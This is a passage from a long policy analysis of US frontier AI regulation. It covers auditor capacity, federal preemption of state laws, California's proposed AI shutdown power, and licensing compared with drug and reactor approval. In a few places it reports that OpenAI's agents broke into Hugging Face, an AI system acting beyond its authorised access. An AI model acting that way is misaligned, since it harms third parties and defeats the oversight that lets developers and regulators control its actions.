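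The FAA delegated parts of its 737 Max review to Boeing. The agency's acting head told Congress that this was "not self-certification" because government officials were directly involved and the agency kept strict oversight (Fox Business' *FAA delegated portions of Boeing’s Max Jet review to company*). A panel of outside experts called the certification system effective and warned against dismantling it (FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*). Flying's excellent overall safety record supports the panel, but a system can work well for most planes and still fail when a manufacturer hides an important change.

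Government staff were not a reliable backup. AirInsight reported that a later Senate investigation found the FAA's certification process was often understaffed and that the agency sometimes lacked the ability to certify complex systems. The Senate Commerce Committee said that warnings from Boeing engineers with relevant expertise had also been ignored. Government testers at an AI company could have the same trouble if they depended on its engineers to explain the model.

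Regulators were also weak at reviewing changes to existing designs. The 737 MAX was an update of an older plane, and inquiries after the crashes raised particular concerns about how the FAA handled such updates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. AI developers update models far more often than manufacturers update planes. An auditor who approved Calder's model in March might see little reason to test a modest-looking update in June, even if the update gave the model tools that made it much more dangerous.

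The comparison with aviation is weakest for the FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors, who would work for outside firms, not the developer. It fits the internal compliance teams in the White House accord better, since their members would be company employees. AI regulators also lack the decades of accident reports that aviation regulators can learn from, and AI systems don't keep much the same design for years, as certified planes do.

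### Are there enough qualified testers?

If each of the six accord signatories had two assessments a year, and each assessment took ten people four months, the work would require 40 full-time staff. CAISI could afford only about 33 on its January allotment, so the government would struggle to do this work alone. Private auditors could offer higher salaries, but they would compete with the developers for the same small group of specialists.

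No single specialist could cover the whole job, which involves biology, cybersecurity, company governance and model behavior. Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms combine their staff and that an accreditation program train academic researchers to take part. They also want a waiting period before people can move between AI companies and auditors. The wait would protect auditors' independence, but it would temporarily exclude some of the people who best understand the newest models.

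Representative Gottheimer's claim that private testers cannot replace government review is strongest for threats that involve classified information, but private employees can hold security clearances. Contractors already run the country's nuclear weapons laboratories with cleared staff, so the government could clear some AI auditors too, although that would take time. An auditor checking whether a company followed its own safety plan would rarely need a clearance.

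AVERI's scale allows several months for an AAL-2 audit, but Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the NSA at most 60 days. The NSA would probably have time only for something closer to AAL-1, unless it started work before the developer submitted the finished model. Private and government review would therefore work better together, with private auditors examining a company throughout the year and government specialists testing for weapons and cyber risks.

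The workload is also likely to grow. Nat Purser, AVERI's policy director, told AP that oversight was getting harder as models became more powerful. Auditors will probably have to rely on AI for more of the analysis, as METR did at OpenAI. They could reduce the risk of bias by using a model from a different company, though few developers would want a rival's system to read their confidential records. An open-weight model running on the developer's computers would avoid that problem, as long as the auditors controlled it and it was good enough for the work.

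## Should federal rules override state AI laws?

California, New York and Illinois already regulate frontier developers, so Congress has to decide whether federal law should override, or preempt, their laws. A federal floor would leave stricter state laws in force, while a ceiling would preempt them.

Suppose a state requires every frontier developer to have one audit a year, and Congress then passes its own AI safety law. The table shows how many audits a developer in that state would need each year.

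| | Federal law requires no audits | Federal law requires two audits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | One, under state law | Two, under federal law |
| Ceiling that covers auditing | None | Two, under federal law |

A floor and a ceiling produce different results only when the state's rules are stricter. If Congress set a ceiling and required no audits, it would abolish the only audit the developer faced. If Congress required two audits, the state's audit would be redundant, but only if it examined the same dangers. If the state's auditor also examined a danger that the federal auditors ignored, a floor might leave the developer with three audits. Somebody would then have to decide whether one broad audit is stricter than two narrow ones.

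### What the states require

The three states' laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those earning over $500 million a year. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois went further by requiring independent audits.

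| Law | What it does | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework; developers report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Adds annual independent audits to similar duties | Audits begin in 2028 |
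| California SB 813 | Sets up a system for independent verification organizations (IVOs) | Signed in 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence | Signed in 2026 |

The last two laws deal with auditors, not developers. Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to implement both faster, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The laws don't appear to require developers to hire auditors, since his advisers later recommended adding that requirement.

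### California's proposed shutdown power

In September 2026, Newsom revived the idea of an AI "kill switch" from a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). His order only asked a four-person panel of experts to study the idea. The panel included Gillian Hadfield, whose work on regulatory markets helped inspire the IVO model.

The panel's recommendations, published on 18 November, would let California shut down an AI system that threatened imminent harm if its developer failed or refused to bring it under control. Developers would have to prepare ways to stop training, disable agents and restrict access, and outside experts would test these regularly. A shutdown order would stay in force while the developer appealed, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The panel conceded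 that models already running on outside servers would be hard to stop.

The panel also wanted most incidents reported within 48 hours and the use of AI to build more capable AI limited by the state. California would license auditors and consider assigning them to developers. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

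Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted the legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Three days later, he still needed legislative leaders to agree to a special session (Focal News, *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety*, 2026). Lawmakers were not due back until 7 December, so the shutdown power was still a proposal in early December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature to turn the recommendations into law.

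A California order to stop training a model would affect customers in every state. The Supreme Court does not automatically strike down state laws with effects elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it rejected a challenge to California's rules for pork sold in the state, although most of the affected farms were outside it. A developer would have a stronger constitutional argument than the pork producers did, because those rules set conditions for sales in California, while such an order could end sales in Texas too.

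### From a moratorium to a floor

The House's 2025 budget bill would have barred states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a version of that moratorium. The proposal offered no federal safety rules in exchange, so the vote is weak evidence of how senators would treat preemption in a bill that included such rules. Tech Times reported that a second attempt, through the annual defense bill, also failed.

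President Trump then tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money. The order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. Congress has not passed a frontier AI statute.

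The administration can still pressure states. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that a Republican frontier AI bill was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement saying that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power (Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

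The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). States could still have regulated how people use AI. According to Tech Times, the sponsors said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

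The July FRONTIER text is narrower but has no expiry date. Section 9(b) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. States keep their general laws and their rules on users of AI, child safety, and government purchasing. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this satisfied Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the June draft.

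On 19 November, Trahan announced that her revised bill would instead set a floor, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in place. She has not published the text, so it isn't clear who would decide which laws are more protective.

### How the July ceiling would work

The word "new" in Section 9(b) is ambiguous. California could argue that SB 53 isn't new because it predates the bill. But the July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. On that reading, "new" would mean in addition to the federal duties, though a court would not have to follow the summary.

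The ceiling would also take effect before the federal rules meant to replace state law. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California would have to stop enforcing SB 53's framework requirement that day, but developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish a federal framework. The tougher federal assessment could come much later, because the regulator must first license an auditor. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Congress could do this by delaying preemption in each area until the matching federal duty begins.

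Another gap would be permanent. The bill's own duties apply only to developers that use more than 10^26 operations, but Section 9(b) shields anyone who builds an AI model. A small company that trained a specialized biology model with a hundredth of that computing would face no federal audit, and no state could require an audit for catastrophic risk. Limiting the shield to companies with federal duties would close this gap.

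Newsom's shutdown power would probably survive, because emergency orders are not one of the three areas. One clause makes the Commerce Secretary's orders the only way to stop a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, but it binds only federal officials. A developer could still argue that an open-ended state order undermines the time limits and hearing that Congress chose. The ceiling would block California's 48-hour reporting rule and its outside tests of shutdown plans, so the state would have less evidence for deciding when to order a shutdown. The attorney general could partly make up for this by opting in to receive the federal reports.

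States could apparently set limits on how dangerous a model may be, but they could not require developers to undergo an outside audit against those limits. They probably could not require a license before release either, since the audit clause covers any "other approval" tied to catastrophic risk.

### The case for one rulebook

Supporters of a single national standard say that conflicting state laws raise costs without making people safer. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, warned on 1 December that small businesses might leave states where compliance is too difficult. He cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they need to do so (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

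That conflict is real, but it doesn't involve frontier safety. A company can publish one framework that meets the strictest state's rules and report every incident by the earliest deadline. The main duties in the frontier laws also fall on large companies, so they would do little to drive small businesses out of a state.

The tech trade group CCIA estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is added tax revenue, based on CCIA's assumption that businesses would adopt AI faster and become more productive. The other $39 billion or so would come from other sources. Federal revenue is usually about 17% of national output, so the added revenue implies roughly $3.3 trillion in extra output.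 If preemption produced only half that extra output, the total savings would fall to about $320 billion.

The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025, most of which have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A ceiling on frontier audits and incident reports would leave those other laws in place, so the $600 billion figure is very weak evidence of the value of Section 9(b).

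A better argument for federal control is that a few states could make decisions for the whole country. If California shut down a model that hospitals in Ohio relied on, some of the harm would fall on patients in Ohio, who could not vote out the officials responsible. Federal officials would answer to voters in both states and have better access to classified evidence.

### Why state lawmakers want to keep their powers

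State lawmakers reply that Congress has been debating AI safety since 2023 without passing a law. On 16 June, 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge state laws in court. Keith reported that Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote the bill that the White House opposed, also objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

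The states' record supports keeping their AI laws. SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and no federal law then required frontier developers to report such incidents. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by failing to put proper safeguards in place. The July FRONTIER text would let states bring such cases under general laws, but a lawsuit comes after the harm, while reporting and audits can reveal a problem earlier.

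Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The July bill divides authority similarly, although Fiefia also plans to bring back his own frontier safety bill. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. If it did, a federal floor and a federal ceiling would have much the same effect at first, but only a floor would let states respond to a new danger before Congress did.

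A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, is the better choice while the federal regulator doesn't exist and nobody has tested its rules. Congress could reconsider a narrow ceiling, which would bar stricter state rules on a limited set of issues, after a few years of federal audits. The drawback of a floor is that developers may have to satisfy several regulators at once.

### Could one audit satisfy everyone?

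Suppose Calder, the invented developer from earlier sections, is in the top federal tier in 2028. Under a floor, it could have to undergo a yearly federal check of its framework, two IVO assessments, an Illinois audit and, if California adopts Newsom's plan, a California audit. If federal officials accepted the Illinois audit in place of the yearly check, and California accepted an IVO assessment in place of its own audit, Calder would have three reviews instead of five.

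Avoiding two audits a year at $1 million each would save Calder only $2 million. The specialists' time matters more, because avoiding two audits at each company would free about as many staff as the federal IVO assessments would need.

The yearly federal check is the easiest to combine with a state audit, because the auditor doesn't need a federal license. If the Illinois audit also tests whether a company follows its own framework, one firm could do a single audit and send the report to both governments. An IVO assessment is harder to replace, because the auditor must judge whether the precautions are good enough and must have a federal license. A state-licensed firm could qualify by getting a federal license too, as long as the state and federal conflict-of-interest rules were compatible.

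Accepting every state's audits would be risky, since a developer could choose the state with the most lenient auditors. In workplace safety, Congress lets states run their own programs if federal officials find them at least as effective as the federal one. The new AI regulator could approve state audit programs on the same terms and withdraw approval if their auditors kept missing problems.

Federal acceptance alone would not remove a state's requirement, so states would also have to accept work done under federal rules. SB 53 already allows this for incident reports by letting California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to its own. The 72-hour deadline in the July FRONTIER text would meet California's current 15-day standard, but it might not qualify if the state shortened its deadline to 48 hours.

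## Would licensing make AI safer at an acceptable cost?

The case for making developers get approval before they release a model has four premises:

- Some harms from AI cannot be undone.
- Developers do not bear the full cost of those harms.
- Penalties imposed after the harm come too late.
- Regulators can tell safe models from unsafe ones.

**Irreversible harm** led to the modern system of drug approval. In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poison used in antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to retrieve it, but more than 100 people died, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for licensing frontier AI. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Inspectors could collect the remaining bottles, but nobody can recall a model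 that the public has downloaded. The argument from irreversible harm is therefore strongest for open releases, and for attacks that could kill many people before anyone noticed that a model was involved.

**A developer's losses** from a catastrophe are limited to what the company owns, so other people would bear most of the cost of a large one. AP reported that Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, and his company, Anthropic, still builds frontier models. His reason is that authoritarian states might otherwise build them first, but his example shows that a developer can think the risk is large and still go ahead. However, developers don't receive all of the benefits either. If a cheap subscription helps a laboratory find a new antibiotic, most of the gain goes to patients. A regulator that counted the harm to outsiders but ignored the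 benefits to them would hold back too many models.

Fines and lawsuits can come too late to prevent harm, but a stop order can take effect after a model is released and before it causes any. Stop orders work only if officials learn of the danger in time, which they did not in the Hugging Face breach. A license avoids this problem for released models, but that breach involved a model OpenAI was still using internally.

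**Telling safe models from unsafe ones** is the hardest part of licensing, because existing tests don't measure the strongest models well. *Certified Safe* concedes that regulators would need a specific list of safety requirements and reliable experiments to show that a model meets each one, and treats better testing as urgent. Licensing could still help if regulators caught only some of the dangerous models that developers would otherwise have released, but it would only add delay if regulators were no better than developers at identifying them.

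Regulators could compensate for weak tests by requiring developers to argue that their systems are safe. Companies that build or run nuclear power plants must already submit a safety case, a structured argument that the plant is acceptably safe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes phasing in the same idea for AI. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each one, and eventually need approval for some of them. But nobody can test a model before it is trained, so the developer's case at that stage would consist of forecasts, security measures and plans for testing. Officials could check the security measures fairly well, but not the forecasts.

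### What drug and reactor approval show

The 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, which is also the longest review allowed under the American AI Security Act. Congress extended that period to 180 days in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad.

Reviews later became much slower, and then faster again. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for quicker reviews. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) covers all 1,355 new drugs approved between 1980 and 2022. The median review took 26.6 months before the 1992 law and 9.9 months after a further law in 2012. Average approvals rose from 23 to 45 a year.

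*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites these figures to argue that clear, early review can be faster than unpredictable enforcement. The figures do show that a well-funded regulator can speed up, but Congress also made approval easier in some cases. The share of new drugs that used a special designation or faster pathway rose from 49% to 74%, and several of these designations and pathways don't require a drug to be better than existing treatments. The review times also leave out the years of clinical trials before a company applies.

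Faster FDA drug review seems to have done more good than harm. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that it gave patients benefits worth 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their upper limit for the harm, based on drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, was about 56,000 years. They converted economic gains into years of life instead of counting surviving patients, so the estimate is indirect. It is still good evidence that slow review can lead to deaths. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, while a misused model could kill people who never used it.

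Review deadlines also had a downside. The FDA aims to decide within six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines, and that those drugs had more safety problems later. The deadlines may have cut short the final discussions about warning labels and risks. Daniel Carpenter, who later wrote a paper on licensing AI with Carson Ezell, *An FDA for AI?*, told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were two to three times more likely to leave the market over safety concerns.

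The FDA disputed the earlier version of this research. Janet Woodcock, its drug chief, said the agency would not approve a drug that wasn't ready, according to CTV News. The researchers rechecked their statistics and stood by the result, but they acknowledge that deadlines may bring net benefits by getting useful drugs to patients sooner. The finding is therefore a reason to design deadlines carefully rather than avoid them. The deadline in the American AI Security Act is harsher than the FDA's because a developer could release its model if the National Security Agency (NSA) ran late, whereas a drug stays off the market if the FDA runs late.

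Reactor licensing is slower than drug approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took almost four years, from 2008 to 2012, to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. It is hard to say how much the long reviews improved safety or how many reactors they prevented, since high construction costs and cheap natural gas also discouraged utilities from building. An AI model would probably be obsolete before a four-year review ended, whereas a reactor can run for decades after one.

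*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) expects an AI approval system to be more flexible than these older ones. That may be optimistic. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the definition of an incident that companies must report was still unsettled.

### What a 60-day wait would cost

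Epoch AI, a research organization, combines results from many tests into a single index of AI capability. Between February 2024 and June 2026, a model typically led that index for seven weeks before another overtook it. The table compares those seven weeks with the lengths of several reviews.

| Review | Length | Number of seven-week leads |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act, first period | 30 days | 0.6 |
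| American AI Security Act, maximum | 60 days | 1.2 |
| December 2024 Senate bill, maximum | 90 days | 1.8 |
| FDA goal for priority drugs | 6 months | 3.7 |
| FDA goal for most other drugs | 10 months | 6.2 |
| Vogtle reactors | 46 months | 29 |

If Calder, the invented developer from earlier sections, had to wait 60 days and its rivals did not, its best model would usually lose first place before anyone could buy it. This is a strong argument against reviewing only some leading developers.

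Delay is a much weaker argument against a rule that covers every developer than against one that covers only some. If every developer waits 60 days, each model arrives 60 days late, but the order of releases stays the same. The delay also doesn't grow with each release, as long as developers can keep working during the review. A company that finishes three models a year can still release three a year.

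The seven-week figure also doesn't measure what customers lose. A model in second place may be nearly as useful as the leader, and a business that has just built its software around one model won't switch every seven weeks. The figure doesn't measure danger either, although officials would most want to examine models with new abilities.

It is better to compare what people lose during the wait with what the review prevents. In the audit example, Calder's model saved five lives a year through faster medical research, so a sixty-day delay would lead to 0.8 more deaths on average. Suppose the NSA finds a flaw that Calder missed, and fixing it cuts the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The fix would save nine lives a year on average.

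If models stay in use for a year, the wait is worthwhile when reviewers find and fix such a flaw in at least one model out of eleven. If the attack would kill 100,000 people, one model out of 110 is enough. All of these numbers are invented, but they help explain why people who agree on the length of the delay can disagree about whether to accept it. Reviewers would have to find serious flaws often to satisfy someone whose worst case is a costly cyberattack, but only rarely to satisfy someone who fears a pandemic.

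A regulator can also shorten the wait by starting early. Under the plan in *Certified Safe*, officials would authorize a training run in advance and agree on the safety requirements and tests while the model was training. Only the final tests and the decision would remain after training. For later updates, Congress could borrow from the FDA's rules for AI medical devices. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) explains that a manufacturer can get advance approval for a defined range of changes and needs a new review only for changes outside it. Under similar rules, Calder could teach its model legal vocabulary without a new review, but would need one to give it control of laboratory equipment.

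### Who would gain from a license

Licensing can protect large companies from competition, as Gary Marcus warned the Senate in 2023. If an application costs $5 million, that is 0.5% of the annual budget of a company that spends $1 billion a year, but 10% for one that spends $50 million. The smaller company also has less money to cover its expenses while it waits for approval.

A high threshold removes much of this problem. Training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $139 million at the chip price assumed earlier, so the application would add less than 4% to the cost of any covered model. Congress could reduce or waive the fee for new companies, as it does for makers of drugs for rare diseases. The delay is harder to fix, because a startup with one product earns nothing from it during the review, while Google still has income from its other businesses.

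Open-source developers would face a larger obstacle if the regulator demanded stronger evidence for releases it couldn't reverse. Some models might get approval for paid use but never for download. That restriction could be justified for a model that helps build weapons, but it would also leave customers more dependent on a few large companies.

Fees can create a different kind of favoritism. Philipson and colleagues estimated that the FDA's fee system was worth $11 billion to $13 billion to drug makers, because they could start selling sooner. AI companies would have similar reasons to pay for a fast regulator, and the regulator might come to treat speed as its main job. Congress could set the fee in law and judge the regulator by the problems it catches as well as by its speed.

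### Would the United States fall behind China?

The answer depends on what the license restricts. Suppose Calder is six months ahead of a Chinese rival, and each needs 120 days to build a new model. If the law delays only public release, Calder can keep improving its models, and its technical lead stays at six months.

Now suppose Calder can't use a new model to build the next one until a 60-day review ends, so each generation takes 180 days. After about a year, Calder has built two more models and its rival has built three. Calder's lead has shrunk from 180 days to 60, and six months later it is gone. Critics are therefore right to worry about a long licensing review that covers internal use, but that kind of review is also the most likely to catch dangers like the Hugging Face breach.

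The best reply is that a license could also protect the lead. A thief who steals a model's weights gets nearly everything the developer gained from training it, so a single theft could erase Calder's six-month lead over its Chinese rival. *Certified Safe* proposes that officials check a company's security before it starts training. If that check prevented one theft, the benefit to the United States could outweigh the harm from several 60-day delays.

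Other policies may also affect competition with China more than a review would. Lau and colleagues reported that, according to Commerce Department records, the department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers by May. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. Still, officials who worry that 60 days of testing will help China should also be concerned about the approved sales.

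*Mutually Assured Deregulation* also cites a mathematical model in which strict regulation becomes the best policy when foreign competition is intense. This is weak support for licensing because the result concerns consumer welfare, and a country could make its consumers better off while losing a military advantage.

### Political abuse

A president could use a licensing agency to reward friendly companies and punish critics. The June order against Anthropic already raised suspicions of such favoritism. Lau and colleagues report that in November Trump pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate their chief executive, and that the directors did so. He used personal influence rather than regulatory power, but his intervention shows that a president may take a close interest in who runs an AI company.

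Supporters can reply that officials already have ways to pressure developers, and that a law with published standards, written reasons and appeals would restrain them. Those safeguards would restrain decisions made openly, but an official could keep an unlicensed model off the market by leaving its application unanswered. That is easier to do quietly than stopping a model already on sale, which requires an order that a court can review.

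Automatic approval after a deadline would prevent this, but it would also let a dangerous model through if the regulator was understaffed. Congress could instead let a developer ask a judge to order a decision within, say, two weeks of a missed deadline. The model would stay off the market during that time, and officials would have to explain the delay in public. A president could still appoint biased regulators, but they would find it harder to hide what they were doing.

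### False assurance

People may trust a licensed model more than they should. Westover and Sheffield raised this objection to Amodei's safety thresholds.

Drug approval shows how much a review can miss. About a third of the new drugs the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action, according to *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*. The FDA can approve drugs for serious diseases early, on incomplete evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* examined 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020 and found that 36 later needed some kind of safety action, typically about two years after approval.

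These numbers are less alarming than they look, because only two of the 36 drugs left the market for safety reasons. Most of the 36 got new warnings, and most of the others stayed on sale with better information for patients. But correcting mistakes after a drug is on sale works because side effects appear gradually. If the NSA missed a model's ability to help design a pandemic virus, the first sign of the mistake could be a pandemic.

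A license should therefore come with monitoring after release, an area where the FDA is weaker. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* found that the FDA relies heavily on manufacturers to report problems with medical devices it has authorized. An AI regulator could avoid some of this weakness by employing its own testers and requiring incident reports. It could also list on each license the tests a model had passed instead of calling the model safe.

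A license can create false confidence in a model's safety, as can an audit or a company's own safety claims. The risk is greater with a license because the government has approved the model, and officials may be slow to admit that they were wrong.

### Where companies, advocates and the president stand

Few of the main participants have explicitly asked for licensing. OpenAI supports federal audits without endorsing the whole FRONTIER Act, a more limited position than Sam Altman's 2023 proposal for a licensing agency. Anthropic's position is unclear because Amodei's November outline was stricter than the company's October draft. According to Common Dreams, AI law researcher Charlie Bullock said that someone should write the bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic should say publicly whether it supports it.

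**Meta** signed the White House accord, which shows only that it accepts voluntary audits. That signature isn't a position on licensing.

The coalition that wrote to the Senate on 16 September included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, it asked for mandatory independent audits and for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". The letter did not use the word "license", but developers may notice little difference between licensing and having to meet a government standard and pass an examination before deploying a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation has separately criticized the FRONTIER Act for letting developers decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat.

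The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for the government to have similar authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks, Lau and colleagues reported. This authority would not require developers to get permission before deploying a model.

Free-market critics expect such powers to spread. David Sacks predicted this of Anthropic's draft, though it would not require a license. The FDA's history gives him some support, because Congress expanded the agency's powers in 1938, 1962 and later decades. But the first two expansions each followed a disaster, so a weak law would not necessarily have stayed weak. Companies might prefer a moderate AI law now to one that Congress writes after a catastrophe.

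Advocates of a ban consider licensing too permissive. In early December, the group Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. Congress might use that time to create a licensing system. The Sanders-Casar bill goes further and would ban superintelligence permanently.

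President Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing" and, in AP's words, "bristled at anything that could hinder the industry". But ten days after he signed the June order, which contains a clause against mandatory licensing, his administration forced Anthropic's models offline. He may object less to government control of releases than to a law that tells him how to exercise it.

### Can a licensing bill become law?

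Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. If every Democrat supported a licensing bill, it would pass the House but need four Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Overriding a veto with all members voting would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so supporters would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

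Those numbers are high but not absurd for a bill with support in both parties. They are less realistic for a license, because Democrats haven't agreed on one. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several competing plans:

- Representative Ro Khanna plans to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place.
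- Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban superintelligence and create an independent safety agency.
- Representative-elect Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, prefers independently verified safety standards with fines for violations.

Representative Ted Lieu, who will join the House leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast. A new House caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen members from both parties. Some form of mandatory testing or auditing therefore seems more likely to become law than a licensing requirement.

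Supporters could also attach AI rules to a bill that Trump wants to sign. In November, lawmakers were trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill, with support from the leaders of both parties in the House. A president is less likely to veto the whole bill over one section. But he can threaten to, and congressional leaders often drop a disputed section to avoid the fight.

Owen Daniels of CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown, suggested to AP that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework. He added that they might struggle to do this and still convince voters that a bill addressed their concerns. The framework covers children, electricity prices, copyright, censorship and education, so a bill could match it closely and do nothing about catastrophic risk.

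Public opinion favors some kind of action. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Lau and colleagues conclude that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy.

Neither result is evidence of support for licensing. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and want audits, a ban or higher taxes on AI companies rather than licensing. The exit poll question also combined AI with data centers, which many voters oppose because of their effect on electricity bills and water supplies. Voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, but none of them was about whether a developer should need permission to release a model. To measure support for licensing, a poll would have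 to describe a license, mention the delay it would cause, and offer mandatory audits as an alternative.
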